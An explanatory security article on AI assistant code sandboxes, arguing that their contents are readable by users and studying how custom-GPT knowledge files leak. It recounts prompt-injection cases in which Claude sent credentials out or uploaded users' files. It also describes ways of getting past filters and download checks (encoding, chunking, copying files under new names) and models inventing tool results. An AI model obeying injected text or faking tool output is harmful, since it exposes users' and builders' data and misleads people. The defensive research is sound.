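# Internal files disclosed by AI assistants on request, and why sandbox contents are assumed to be readable

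## What an AI assistant's sandbox is and who can reach it

Many AI assistants can run programs as well as write text. When a user asks ChatGPT, Claude or a similar product to clean a table or draw a graph, the assistant writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the company behind the product supplies. In most respects the sandbox is an ordinary Linux machine, and many of the files on it were not put there by the user. Users have repeatedly asked assistants to list these files, print them or pack them into an archive for download, and assistants have often done so. Security engineers therefore design sandboxes on the assumption that users can obtain anything that code running inside can read.

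### One request, from upload to chart

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of monthly sales and asks for a chart. The model is a neural network that reads the request and produces text, but it cannot open the file or draw the chart on its own. The harness is the program around the model. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes it as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. A tool call is structured output that the model uses to request an action, such as running a command. The command runs in the sandbox.

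The spreadsheet must be in the sandbox before the model can work on it. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the developer documentation for ChatGPT's code tool, any file in the model's input goes into the sandbox automatically. The model then produces a command, such as a few lines of Python that load the sheet and print its column names. The harness passes the command to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the result as text. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the equivalent documentation for Claude, lists the printed output, any error messages, and a number that indicates success or failure. This text joins the model's context, the running record from which the model produces its next output. If the program failed, the model can rewrite it and try again.

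The finished chart is an image file inside the sandbox, so the application has to download it. In Anthropic's version, every shell command gets a new, empty output folder. When the command finishes, the service collects the files at the top level of that folder and gives each an identifier that the application can use to download it. Files saved anywhere else stay in the sandbox, but according to the documentation, a later request can have Claude copy them into the output folder.

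Data routinely reaches the user from the sandbox in two ways, as printed text, which passes through the model, and as downloadable files. A command that prints the first lines of a spreadsheet will do the same for any other readable file if the path is changed, and a folder that delivers an image will also deliver an archive.

The amount of the provider's own software inside the sandbox varies. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro that draws on tests from 2024, Park inferred the layout of ChatGPT's sandbox partly from the processes running in it. The sandbox ran Debian Linux. A small web server inside it exchanged files and code with ChatGPT's backend, and a Jupyter kernel ran the Python code piece by piece, keeping the variables between pieces. Uploaded and generated files shared one folder. Anthropic at first ran even the harness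 for its hosted agents in the same container as the code the model wrote. It later moved the harness out, partly to keep credentials away from that code. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string.

Sandboxes also differ in how long they last. OpenAI discards a developer's container after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic's containers can be paused and resumed for up to 30 days after creation, so a file may still be readable weeks after it was uploaded.

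### What a sandbox holds

By volume, most of the sandbox's contents are the operating system, programming languages and public software libraries, which anyone could download elsewhere. The sandbox also holds the provider's runtime code, such as the web server that Park found, and instruction files, which tell the model how to do particular jobs. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI*, reported a new folder of "skills" in ChatGPT's sandbox. Each skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts or other resources.

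The sandbox may also hold other people's documents. OpenAI lets customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and upload documents for them to draw on, called knowledge files. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) describes how all the knowledge files go into a folder in the sandbox if the builder turns on code execution. According to Park's study, the user's own uploads go into the same folder by default.

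Environment variables, the named settings that a program inherits when it starts, are less visible and often hold addresses and passwords. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, asked ChatGPT to explore its container and explain how it could install software without internet access. The resulting report listed variables that pointed to an internal package registry, a server that hands out software libraries, along with the username "reader" and a password. The sandbox had no general outbound network access, but it could reach this internal OpenAI service. OpenAI has since stopped using that kind of shared registry. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the company confirmed that it had retired the affected instance after researchers showed that containers of different accounts could communicate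 through it.

Few providers publish a list of what their sandboxes contain. Manus, which gives its assistant a whole virtual machine for each task, says the machine holds the user's attachments, the files the assistant creates, and configuration, including tokens that the user uploaded or that Manus assigned for calling other services. It also tells users that they can ask for the code in a zip file, so at least on Manus, asking for the contents is an intended use of the product.

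### What isolation protects

Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, reach the network and use the hardware. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the code's requests. A container is a group of processes that run on the host machine's kernel but have a restricted view of the system, with their own files and process list. Every container on the host shares that kernel, so a bug in it may let a hostile program out. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, and a microVM is a slimmed-down virtual machine. In the open-source system gVisor, according to its *Security Model*, a program called the Sentry handles the sandboxed code's requests in place of the kernel and may make only a restricted set of requests to the real one. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its chat product.

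The difference shows up in a simple test. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, installed five sandbox products on one server and asked each for its kernel version. The container product returned the host's version string, character for character. gVisor returned a synthetic one, and the three microVM products each returned their own. The two researchers also took 14 kernel features associated with past attacks and counted how many the code inside could reach. The count was 5 for gVisor and 11 for the container product, but the microVMs ranged from 7 to 12, so the type of sandbox is a rather poor guide to exposure on this measure. (Reaching a feature is also not the same as exploiting it.)

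gVisor (2019) is meant to prevent an untrusted container from attacking or spying on the host's kernel or other processes on the host. Code inside the container may still read and write the files that the operator has made available, because it needs them to do its work. If an operator connects a folder on the host to the sandbox and a program inside reads it, gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* classes the result as "intended behavior".

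A sandbox can isolate the host well and still leave its own files readable. *SandboxEval* (2025), a test suite for environments that run untrusted code, found 527 readable files in 136 directories on one container platform, within the depth that its tests searched. Code could learn a good deal about the system, but nearly all of that information described the container, and it offered little help in escaping to the host. Such isolation protects the host, but it doesn't stop code in the container from reading a confidential document stored among those files.

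### The parties, and prompt injection

The provider is the company that runs the assistant. The builder is whoever customises it by writing standing instructions or uploading knowledge files. The user is the person in the conversation, and a third party is anyone else. One person can hold two of these roles, as when a builder tries out a chatbot. Users can also give other people access. On Manus, someone who receives a shared task sees only the messages and output files, but an invited collaborator can instruct the assistant and use it to read and change the sandbox's contents.

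A third party without an invitation can still steer the model through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives both its instructions and the material it is processing as text, and has no dependable way of telling them apart. In direct prompt injection, the text arrives through the user's side of the conversation. The user is often the attacker and wants to override the builder's or provider's rules, but not always. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee had no bad intent,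 and to the model the request looked like any other from a user.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker's instructions reach the model through something it reads on the user's behalf. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the person prompting the model was the user. They showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could plant instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and they demonstrated this on Bing's chatbot among other systems. *Generative AI Models* (2024), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, likewise says the manipulation comes from unchecked third-party sources, such as websites, emails or documents, rather than from the user. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) adds that the system must retrieve the planted text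 in response to a natural question. A spreadsheet that the user uploads by hand already meets that condition.

A user can ask for the sandbox's files in plain words, without either kind of injection, and the model may treat the request as harmless.

### The disclosure assumption, stated precisely

In the rule, "code in the sandbox" means any program that could run there, including ones the assistant has not yet written. What such code can read includes files, environment variables, the memory of processes within reach, and replies from any network service that accepts connections from inside. The rule should also cover files that only root, the sandbox's administrator account, can open, because file permissions inside the sandbox are weak protection. gVisor's developers treat a flaw that lets a program read what root inside the sandbox could read as minor, since the damage stays within one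 sandbox, and Manus lets its users become root.

"The user can obtain" describes the worst case that a design should allow for. The model may decline a request, or a filter may block the answer, but these measures fail too often for a design to rely on them. Anthropic likewise distinguishes safeguards on the model, which only shape what an assistant tends to do, from the environment, which determines what it can do. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through the actions of a user, an attacker or the model acting on its own initiative.

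The assumption that sandbox contents are readable does not extend to the host, other people's sandboxes or the model's weights, as long as code in the sandbox cannot reach them. It also excludes the system prompt, the standing instructions in the model's context, unless a copy is stored in a file. People also extract system prompts, but they do so through the conversation, without needing a sandbox.

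gVisor's developers rank attackers by what they control at the outset, from someone who can only send network traffic into a sandbox up to someone who runs the host. On that scale the user of an assistant starts fairly high, since the normal operation of the product lets that user have programs run inside. A third party usually starts lower and has to work through the model.

| Who reads | What they control | What they could gain |
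|---|---|---|
| User | The conversation, the uploads and, through the model, the commands | The provider's runtime and instruction files, the builder's knowledge files, environment variables, replies from internal services |
| Invited collaborator | The same conversation and sandbox | The user's uploads and generated files, and any tokens stored with them |
| Builder | Standing instructions, knowledge files, connected outside services | The user's uploads, if a connected service carries them out |
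| Third party who writes a document, web page or message | Text that the model reads | The user's files, if there is a way to send them out |
| Third party with a separate account | Their own sandbox, and any service it shares with others | Other users' data, if the shared service lets it through |

### Reading, sending out and escaping

gVisor's classification of security issues separates events that have different causes and remedies. This makes it more useful here than the language of news reports, which tend to call any leak involving a sandbox an escape.

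A program running in the sandbox can read any file there that its account has permission to open, without breaching the sandbox's isolation. The user needs no further step to see the contents, because the ordinary channels for text and files deliver them. Blocking the sandbox's network access does not prevent this.

Exfiltration means moving data to someone who should not have it. gVisor's category for exfiltration covers only data that leaves by a route the sandbox's configuration should have closed. Routes that the configuration leaves open can be just as harmful. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that any setup which allows outbound traffic can still leak whatever the assistant can read. This happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, which runs code in a virtual machine and must be able to contact Anthropic's servers. Hidden instructions in a malicious file led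 Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account through an approved address, without any breach of the virtual machine.

An escape happens when code gets past the sandbox's isolation and runs on the host. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could lead to an escape from the sandbox of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reported that the attack reached from there into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Stronger isolation is the right defense against that kind of attack, but it would not have protected Cowork's users, and it does not stop a user from asking for a copy of the instruction files.

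Even specialists still use "escape" in the looser sense. In October 2026 the security company AIR described a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation, and one of AIR's founders spoke of agents that "escape the sandbox". *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the flaw was in the network filter. Code could exploit the way the filter checked certificates to send data to destinations off the approved list. In gVisor's terms that is exfiltration, and the fix belongs in the filter.

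## How a request becomes a copy of a file

The argument for the disclosure assumption has four premises, all of them about the normal operation of the product:

1. The user influences which code runs.
2. That code can read the file.
3. The code's results return to the user.
4. No filter along the way can recognise every form in which the file might come out.

If all four conditions hold for a file, the user can obtain it, though perhaps not on the first attempt. To keep the file private, a designer has to make at least one of them false, which is possible but usually makes the assistant less useful.

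### Choosing the code

The model usually writes the program and the user only asks for a result, but the user still has a great deal of influence. In *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024), a blogger exploring ChatGPT's sandbox found that stating a goal sometimes worked better than naming a command. The sandbox lacked the usual tools for showing its network address, but when the blogger asked for the address, ChatGPT wrote a Python program that found it. Users can also supply their own code. The blogger uploaded a compiled program, and ChatGPT ran it on the first try.

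The premise is false if the application runs only fixed code. Suppose a service has six prewritten chart functions, and the model may only choose one and name the columns to plot. If none of the functions takes a file path from the model, no request can open a different file. That condition is easy to break by accident. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) considers a scientific program that an AI agent edits and a script compiles. If the agent can edit the script, or even just pass it options, the agent can make it print a file that the script was only supposed to compile.

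### Opening the file

An operator can leave a file in the sandbox and still make it unreadable to the model's code. The blogger had managed to read the source of the web server through which ChatGPT's backend reaches the sandbox, and suggested running that server under a separate account. File permissions would then block the read. They would stop helping if the user could become root, as on Manus, or if the server passed its own files to whoever asked. (It did have a function for sending out a file by its path.)

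Forbidding particular commands protects a file less well than forbidding access to it. Roy had source files that the compiler needed to read but a coding agent was not supposed to see. The harness offered a list of forbidden commands and paths, and a sandbox that blocked paths. Roy identified fifteen ways the contents could reach the agent. The sandbox alone covered seven, the list alone covered one, both covered two, and neither covered the other five. One of the uncovered routes was a compiler mode that prints a source file instead of compiling it. Over five weeks, Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586. Roy based most of this analysis on documentation and tried only two of the routes, both of which the harness refused, so the counts describe what the controls cover and can't be read as a success rate for attacks.

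Roy's partial solution is to keep the files under a second account, outside the agent's file system, and have an intermediary run the compiler and return a filtered reply. But compiler errors include the source line that triggered them, so the protection depends on how well the filter removes those lines.

### Getting the result out

The simplest way for an assistant to give the user a file's contents is to print them, and the main limit is length. When the blogger asked for the web server's main program, which was 28,197 bytes long, ChatGPT cut the text off. The blogger then had it print about 5,000 bytes at a time and joined the pieces by hand. It later turned out that ChatGPT would provide the file as an attachment by copying it into the folder for generated files and returning a link.

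Download services make it easy to copy files out of a sandbox. In OpenAI's API, the model's message includes a citation for each file the model created, with the identifiers an application needs to download it. In the newer sandboxes OpenAI hosts for agents, the service publishes every file in an output folder when the model finishes its turn, and those copies remain available after the sandbox expires.

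Generated documents are a less obvious way for a file to leave the sandbox. A Word report can include an instruction file as an appendix, and a spreadsheet can hold it in a column. A rule that blocks archives but allows documents therefore does little to prevent disclosure.

Even if the application shows the user neither program output nor files, the model can describe what it has read. A paraphrase loses detail and may contain mistakes, so it is a poor way to copy a program, but it may be all the user needs from a price list or a set of instructions. Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files* reported that OpenAI warns people who build custom GPTs, on the upload page, that conversations may include file contents and that users can download the files if code execution is on.

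### Filters and disguised copies

A provider could check all of an assistant's output and block whatever matches a protected file. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved in *LLM Censorship* that no such filter can work in general. If a text is forbidden, an encrypted copy must be forbidden too, at least for a user who can decrypt it. But for any output the filter permits, some reversible transformation, such as a cipher, turns a forbidden text into exactly that output, and the filter cannot determine whether the user can reverse it. To be safe, it would have to forbid every output, so the only consistent policies are to permit everything or to permit nothing.

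The proof assumes that the model can carry out any transformation the user describes. Language models make mistakes at this, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with a code interpreter can use a program to do it. The result also describes the worst case. An imperfect filter can still be useful, since it will stop a user who asks for a file and would otherwise get it word for word.

Experiments suggest that filters stop few disguises that their designers did not anticipate. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams protected a six-character secret in a chatbot's instructions. One of the winning defenses removed the secret even when it was encoded in base64, base32 or hexadecimal. Attackers still broke all 44 accepted defenses at least once, for instance by having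 the model put each character on its own line with a note on whether it was a capital. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a filter that undid known encodings before looking for a secret. It failed every time against a cipher they had deliberately left out, which shifts each letter by thirteen places. The older models used in these tests had to do the encoding themselves, whereas a program in a sandbox would do it without errors.

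Some attacks get past a filter without encoding the data. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tried a filter that looked for complete lines of a protected file. Two attacks got past it by sending a secret value without the text before it on the line.

Rahman and Kim had more success with a list of approved destinations, which stopped every attack regardless of encoding. Such a list works against a third party who wants the data sent elsewhere, but it can't stop the user from obtaining a file, because the user is an approved destination.

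### A 30 MB file and a 1 MB limit

Suppose a provider turns off downloads and limits each reply to 1 MB of text. A user wants a 30 MB file that isn't plain text, so the code first converts it to base64, which writes every three bytes as four printable characters. The file grows to 40 MB, so the user needs 40 replies. After joining them and reversing the conversion, the user has the original file. The user can then compare checksums (short fingerprints computed from the contents) to make sure nothing went missing.

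A smaller limit makes this slower. The table shows how many replies the user would need under stricter rules, for the same file and for a 40-character password.

| What one reply may contain | 30 MB file | 40-character password |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB of text | 40 | 1 |
| 10 KB of text | 4,000 | 1 |
| One number from 0 to 255 | 30 million | 40 |
| Yes or no | 240 million | 320 |

The third premise holds even when output is limited to numbers, because a number can stand for one byte of the file. In practice the limit protects a large file, but a patient user can still extract a password. The same is true of a service that can only choose between two approved messages, since each choice carries one bit. Numeric output is safe if the code is also fixed. If the only available program computes the average of a column, the user learns the average but cannot request the 900th byte of another file.

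Limits on use have a similar effect. The blogger kept reaching ChatGPT's message quota and had to spread the work over several sittings, but finished it. Sandbox expiry doesn't help much either, at least for files that belong to the image, because the next sandbox contains the same file and the user can continue from the next piece. A limit does give the provider more time to notice the copying, and 4,000 unusual requests are easier to notice than one.

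### ChatGPT's container in 2024 and 2026

In May 2024 Marco Figueroa, who managed bug-bounty programs for generative AI at Mozilla, asked ChatGPT to improve some Python code and got an error about a missing directory. This made him suspect there was a real file system behind the chat. *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* (Figueroa, 2024) recounts how he asked ChatGPT to list the top-level directory, and it did. He then found a folder of OpenAI's internal files, uploaded a script, ran it, moved it, and listed the new location to check that it was there. He also had a custom GPT pack its knowledge files into a zip archive. He reported that when he shared a conversation, a second account could open a file from it.

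Figueroa called all this a "pure design flaw" in an interview with Dark Reading. OpenAI replied that none of it was unexpected or a vulnerability, and that his research contained technical inaccuracies. That June, the blogger had found a note that OpenAI had left for users in the sandbox: "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system". OpenAI seems right about users reading files in their own sandboxes, but the shared conversation is different because it gave a second person access.

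The sandbox has become more capable since then. Willison found in January 2026 that ChatGPT could run shell commands directly and execute programs in ten more languages, even on a free account. It could also download files from the web into the sandbox, but only from addresses already mentioned in the conversation. *Playing in the ChatGPT Sandbox*, an undated post, describes a sandbox image built in December 2025. ChatGPT still zipped its home directory for download on request, and it could save results too long for the chat as a file and link to it. It listed more than 100 environment variables but masked the sensitive values. It is unclear whether the model or a separate filter masked them, but masking values in the reply does not stop code in the sandbox from reading them.

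OpenAI says more or less outright that sandbox contents in its developer product should be assumed readable. It says that code an agent writes can read the environment variables, so real secrets should stay outside the sandbox.

### Why refusals vary

ChatGPT sometimes refused the blogger's requests on the grounds that security rules did not allow system commands. Asking again in a new chat worked, and once ChatGPT had run one command, it ran the rest.

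The same request can produce different answers, in part because a model picks its words with some randomness. Rahman and Kim ran an identical test on GPT-4o twice, using web pages with planted instructions. The model leaked the secret in 64 of 160 trials the first time and 51 of 160 the second. Wording mattered far more, as success rates for five versions of one planted instruction ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Attackers in the 2024 competition also found that starting with a few harmless questions made the model more cooperative.

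An assistant may also refuse because it has misunderstood its instructions. According to *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, OpenAI had told the model to work in one folder because that gave better results, and ChatGPT mistook this advice for a technical restriction. It would tell users that it could not write to other folders, and then write to them. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a file is inaccessible.

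### Real listings and invented ones

A detailed listing does not prove that the files exist. In December 2022, before ChatGPT could run code, Willison (2022) pointed to an experiment in which Jonas Degrave had it act as a Linux terminal. The output was surprisingly realistic and even included replies from an imaginary copy of ChatGPT.

Models with access to real tools still sometimes invent results. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) identifies four conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 mostly older models and found that they reported tool results without having run any tool in up to 42.5 percent of cases, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the harness accepted a final answer without running the tool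 when a model wrote a tool request and the answer in the same message.

A model may also make up what a tool leaves blank. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with unusable tool results. When the result was marked as an error, the model reported the failure. When it was marked as a success but the value was blacked out, 45.3 percent of answers under one typical set of instructions were false, either about the value or about why it was missing. A provider that quietly blanks out a protected file may therefore cause the model to make up the file's contents.

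The best check is the record the harness keeps. ChatGPT's activity panel shows the commands that ran and their output, and Willison notes that the model can't fake those logs. In OpenAI's developer interface, each run of the code tool appears as a separate item in the response. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the program that runs the tools uses a key the model can't access to sign a receipt for every call.

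Without such a record, a user can upload a file of random data and ask for its checksum, which a model has practically no chance of guessing. A correct answer means that code ran on that file, but not that whatever the model reports next is true. A working download is also good evidence, though the model may have just written the file itself. Familiar details, such as the sandbox's kernel version and user name, are weaker evidence because a model could have learned them from the web, where Bugcrowd, which ran OpenAI's bounty program, published both.

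### Client software and Kerckhoffs's principle

Web and phone app developers have long followed a similar rule, that anything shipped to the client is public. The client is the part of a program that runs on the user's machine. If a developer puts a password in it, someone will find it, however well it's hidden. The argument is the same as for the sandbox but simpler, because the user owns the machine and can read the files without asking a model for them.

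In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a provider should be able to publish its sandbox's runtime code without putting anyone at risk. Figueroa worried, with some reason, that such code helps attackers find an unknown flaw and break out. While reading the web server's source, the blogger noticed that one function added a slash to file paths and a similar one did not, which looked a little like a bug. Nothing came of it, but a serious attacker would look for such inconsistencies. Keeping the code secret might delay the discovery of a flaw, but it would be unwise to rely on secrecy to prevent it.

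Unlike shipped client software, which the user keeps for good, the sandbox stays on the provider's machine, so the provider can log what runs there, slow down a user who is on the fortieth reply, and leave a file out of the next sandbox image. But a sandbox may be able to reach services inside the provider's network that a program on the user's laptop could not, such as the package registry that Willison found.

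"Public" is the wrong word for much of what a sandbox holds. Everyone who installs an app gets the same files, but a spreadsheet that one user uploads is normally only in that user's sandbox, and the risk is that a third party will get it. Kerckhoffs's principle also fits knowledge files badly, because their value lies in the text itself and the builder has no key to change after someone copies it.

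## Files uploaded to custom chatbots: what was measured

Most evidence about files leaving a sandbox comes from one person's sessions with one assistant. The data on knowledge files, which builders upload to custom GPTs, are better because builders published hundreds of thousands of GPTs and anyone with an account could question them. The largest study is *When GPT Spills the Tea*, by researchers at CISPA, a German information security research center, and the software company Flexera. It tested how often a stranger could download these files. Success depended almost entirely on whether the builder had turned on Code Interpreter, ChatGPT's code tool.

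### From a polite request to a blocked link

OpenAI introduced GPTs on November 6, 2023. Four days later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs could be leaking your sensitive data* (2023) reported that users could download a GPT's knowledge files just by asking for them. By November 14, OpenAI had added a warning to the upload page. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) mentioned the downloads when describing how GPTs work.

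Three early studies tried to extract knowledge files through conversation alone. Yu and colleagues tested 216 GPTs in 2023. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, tested 1,000 that they considered potentially risky, and succeeded with 41.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered 7,706 GPTs and also tried to download the original files. Most of the downloads failed, which they attributed to unknown problems in ChatGPT's backend. The CISPA team later found that the cause was an access check OpenAI had put on the download links.

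These studies generally counted an attack as successful if the GPT produced a file's name or contents, but they had no reliable list of the real files to check the answers against. Since models sometimes invent files, the studies' success rates are hard to interpret. The CISPA team avoided this problem by reading the real file names in the messages that ChatGPT's servers sent to the user's browser.

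### Five routes out of a GPT

In July 2024, the team searched the GPT Store for the 10,000 most common English words and got records for 651,022 GPTs, of which 154,870 had knowledge files, about four each on average. Talking to all of them would have taken four to six years under ChatGPT's message limits, so the team chose the 1,000 most used GPTs and 500 random ones. It was able to question 1,466 of these and recorded 11,820 messages between server and browser.

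File data reached the user in five ways:

| Route | What the user could obtain | Needed Code Interpreter? |
|---|---|---|
| Store record | File identifiers, types and number | No |
| Message that sets up the GPT | Identifiers, titles, types and sizes | No |
| Messages from the file search tool | Identifiers, titles and full text, for some files | No |
| Sandbox | The original files | Yes |
| The model's replies | Titles and some contents, with omissions and inventions | No |

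The first two routes carried information that the user's browser didn't need. The set-up message, for example, didn't appear in the conversation, but anyone who inspected the browser's network traffic could read it.

The file search tool disclosed much more. When a GPT used it, the server sent the full text of files to the browser, exposing 55.3 percent of the knowledge files in the GPTs tested. The server sent small files first and left out the rest once the total reached roughly 100,000 tokens (word fragments used to measure text). The team saw no difference in these messages or the set-up messages when its prompt was a single blank space, so a user didn't need to ask a clever question.

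Asking the model for its file titles was less reliable. Its answers scored 0.842 for accuracy against the real titles with Code Interpreter on, and 0.654 with it off. The lower score is expected, because a model without a sandbox can't list a folder. Some GPTs listed only some of their files, and others made files up.

The team also tested bots it had built on two other chatbot platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. The Poe bot summarized its knowledge files on request, and a "View sources" button opened a window with their titles and contents. The FlowGPT bot refused every request, and the team found no file data in its messages, but a few refusals from one bot are weak evidence that its files were safe.

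### Why a copy could be downloaded

The team tested the sandbox route on 450 GPTs with knowledge files. It obtained original files from 284 of the 296 GPTs that had Code Interpreter on (95.95 percent) and from none of the 154 that had it off. It downloaded 1,177 of the 1,266 files in the first group and none of the 587 in the second. The zero in the second group is expected, because those GPTs had no sandbox to download files from.

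The access check stopped users from downloading the original file, but not a copy of it. When a user asked for the original, ChatGPT provided a download link, but clicking it returned a file-not-found error. Such a link did work for the GPT's builder. The team then had the GPT copy the file under a new name and link to the copy, and that link worked for the user too.

This behavior fits a check attached to the original file's record. The download service could identify an uploaded file as the builder's from that record. A copy had identical contents but a new record, created in the user's own session, with no link to the builder. The check restricted access to the original record but didn't protect the information in it, which the code could already read before the check applied.

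Zipping a file has the same effect as copying it, because the archive is also a new file. One user described obtaining a knowledge file this way in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Can a customGPT access the knowledge base of another customGPT*.

The team classes the flaw as broken access control, which is fair because OpenAI evidently meant to stop the downloads. But the flaw is not easy to fix at the point of download. Like filters in general, a check that compares outgoing files with the originals would catch an exact copy but miss a disguised one. OpenAI could instead block every file that the code writes after opening a knowledge file. That would stop the copying, but it would also stop a GPT from charting the builder's data, which may be why the builder turned the tool on.

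OpenAI's sharing settings have a similar limit. *Sharing and publishing GPTs* distinguishes people who "can chat" with a GPT from people who "can view settings". Users of a public GPT get only the first permission, so they can't open the configuration page, but the model they chat with still has access to the files.

### What turning the tool off left exposed

The team's main advice to builders was to turn Code Interpreter off. The team's evidence supports this as a way to protect the original files, but according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, GPTs accept some file types only with the tool on.

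Turning the tool off did not protect the text, because file search worked without a sandbox. The team therefore suggested uploading about 100,000 tokens of random filler, so that the server would send the filler to the browser instead of the real documents. The team did not report testing this. The server appeared to choose files by size, so the filler files would have to be smaller than the real ones, regardless of upload order. The sounder remedy, which the team also suggested, was for OpenAI to stop sending text the browser did not need. Searching files on a server does not require sending that text, so the leak came from how OpenAI built the search and is not a reason to stop keeping files out of the sandbox.

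### From 284 GPTs to 79,838

The team estimated that 79,838 GPTs were at risk of leaking original files. They multiplied the 83,208 GPTs in the store records that had both knowledge files and Code Interpreter by 95.95 percent, the share of attempts that succeeded (284 of 296). The exact figure is misleading because, with 296 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93 to 98 percent, which gives a range of roughly 77,000 to 81,000 GPTs.

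That range assumes the tested GPTs were typical, and there is some reason to doubt it. Code Interpreter was on in 66 percent of the test sample but in 54 percent of all GPTs with files, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample of 450. The sample may have leaned toward popular GPTs, as the set of 1,466 did, or builders may have changed their settings after the store records were made. (The records date from July 2024, and a message reproduced in the study dates from December.) The mismatch does not necessarily bias the estimate, since the team applied its rate only to GPTs with the tool on, but the estimate could be biased if the builders in the sample were more or less careful than others.

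The estimate of 388,656 files is harder to check because the team did not show how it arrived at the number. It equals about 4.9 files for each GPT at risk. In the download test, the team obtained an average of just under four files per GPT with the tool on, and scaling that up gives about 331,000. The team may have used actual file counts from the store records, which would be a better method. Several hundred thousand files is a reasonable reading, but the digits after the first are not very reliable.

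The success rate may also understate how many GPTs had readable files. Six of the 12 failures occurred because the sandbox could not produce a download link for any file. The code in those GPTs could probably still have printed the text, but the team counted only downloads as successes.

Files counted as "at risk" may not have been taken by anyone else, and the builder may not have minded if they were. Many of the uploads were pictures made with OpenAI's own image generator. Two members of the team reviewed 566 PDFs from the download test. They labeled 163 (28.8 percent) as infringing copyright because each contained an explicit notice against reproduction. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and training materials for certification exams priced at more than $2,000. The reviewers considered 365 potentially legitimate, such as lecture slides and research papers, and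 could not classify the other 38.

The team calls this an approximate lower bound on infringement, but the figure is a count of PDFs with a particular kind of notice. A company that uploads its own manual infringes nothing, even if the manual forbids copying, while some of the research papers in the "legitimate" group may well have belonged to a publisher. Still, the books raise a problem that the builder's settings don't address. If a builder uploads a pirated textbook, the download harms the rights holder, who had no say in whether Code Interpreter was on.

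### Instructions that forbid disclosure

The other six failed downloads came from GPTs whose builders had told them not to disclose their files. The team could still read file contents in these six through the file search tool. Su and colleagues had recommended an instruction of this kind, which told the GPT never to reveal its sources, share file names or provide download links, though they expected it to help only "to some extent".

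Six refusals are weak evidence of how well the instructions work, because the team did not report how many of the 284 leaking GPTs had similar ones. The team therefore ran a separate experiment with three instructions taken from GPTs that had refused. The first was a long set of confidentiality rules that declared file names and contents secret and forbade making them available for download. The second told the GPT to refuse requests to list its files with Python and never to explain how it was built. The third was much shorter and banned showing the prompt and downloading or copying files. It also limited the GPT to questions about Magento, a system for running online shops.

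The team paired each instruction with each of three role prompts from a public collection, and also tried each instruction without a role. That made 12 GPTs, all with the same four invented stories as knowledge files. The table shows how many of the four files the team could download from each GPT.

| Role prompt | Long confidentiality rules | Refusal to list files | Short ban on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
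| First role | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Front-end web developer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Socrates | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| No role | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The long rules worked perfectly on their own but failed completely when combined with each role. A likely reason is that a protective instruction is just more text in the model's context. When it is the only text there, a request to copy a file conflicts with the GPT's whole purpose. Adding a role gives the model another task to balance against the rules. The web developer prompt also included instructions to merge the code into a single file and write no explanations, so copying a file may have looked like part of the work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Socrates role gave the GPT no such reason to handle files, and it still leaked all four.

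It is easier to see why the instruction not to list files failed. It did not mention copying, and the team's request named the file, so the chatbot did not have to list anything. It is unclear why the same instruction worked with the first role.

The team concluded that clear, explicit wording works best, since the short ban named the operation used in the attack. That may be right, but the same instruction also limited the GPT to questions about Magento, so the GPT may have refused to copy a story because the request was off topic. Testing the ban without the topic limit would separate the two explanations.

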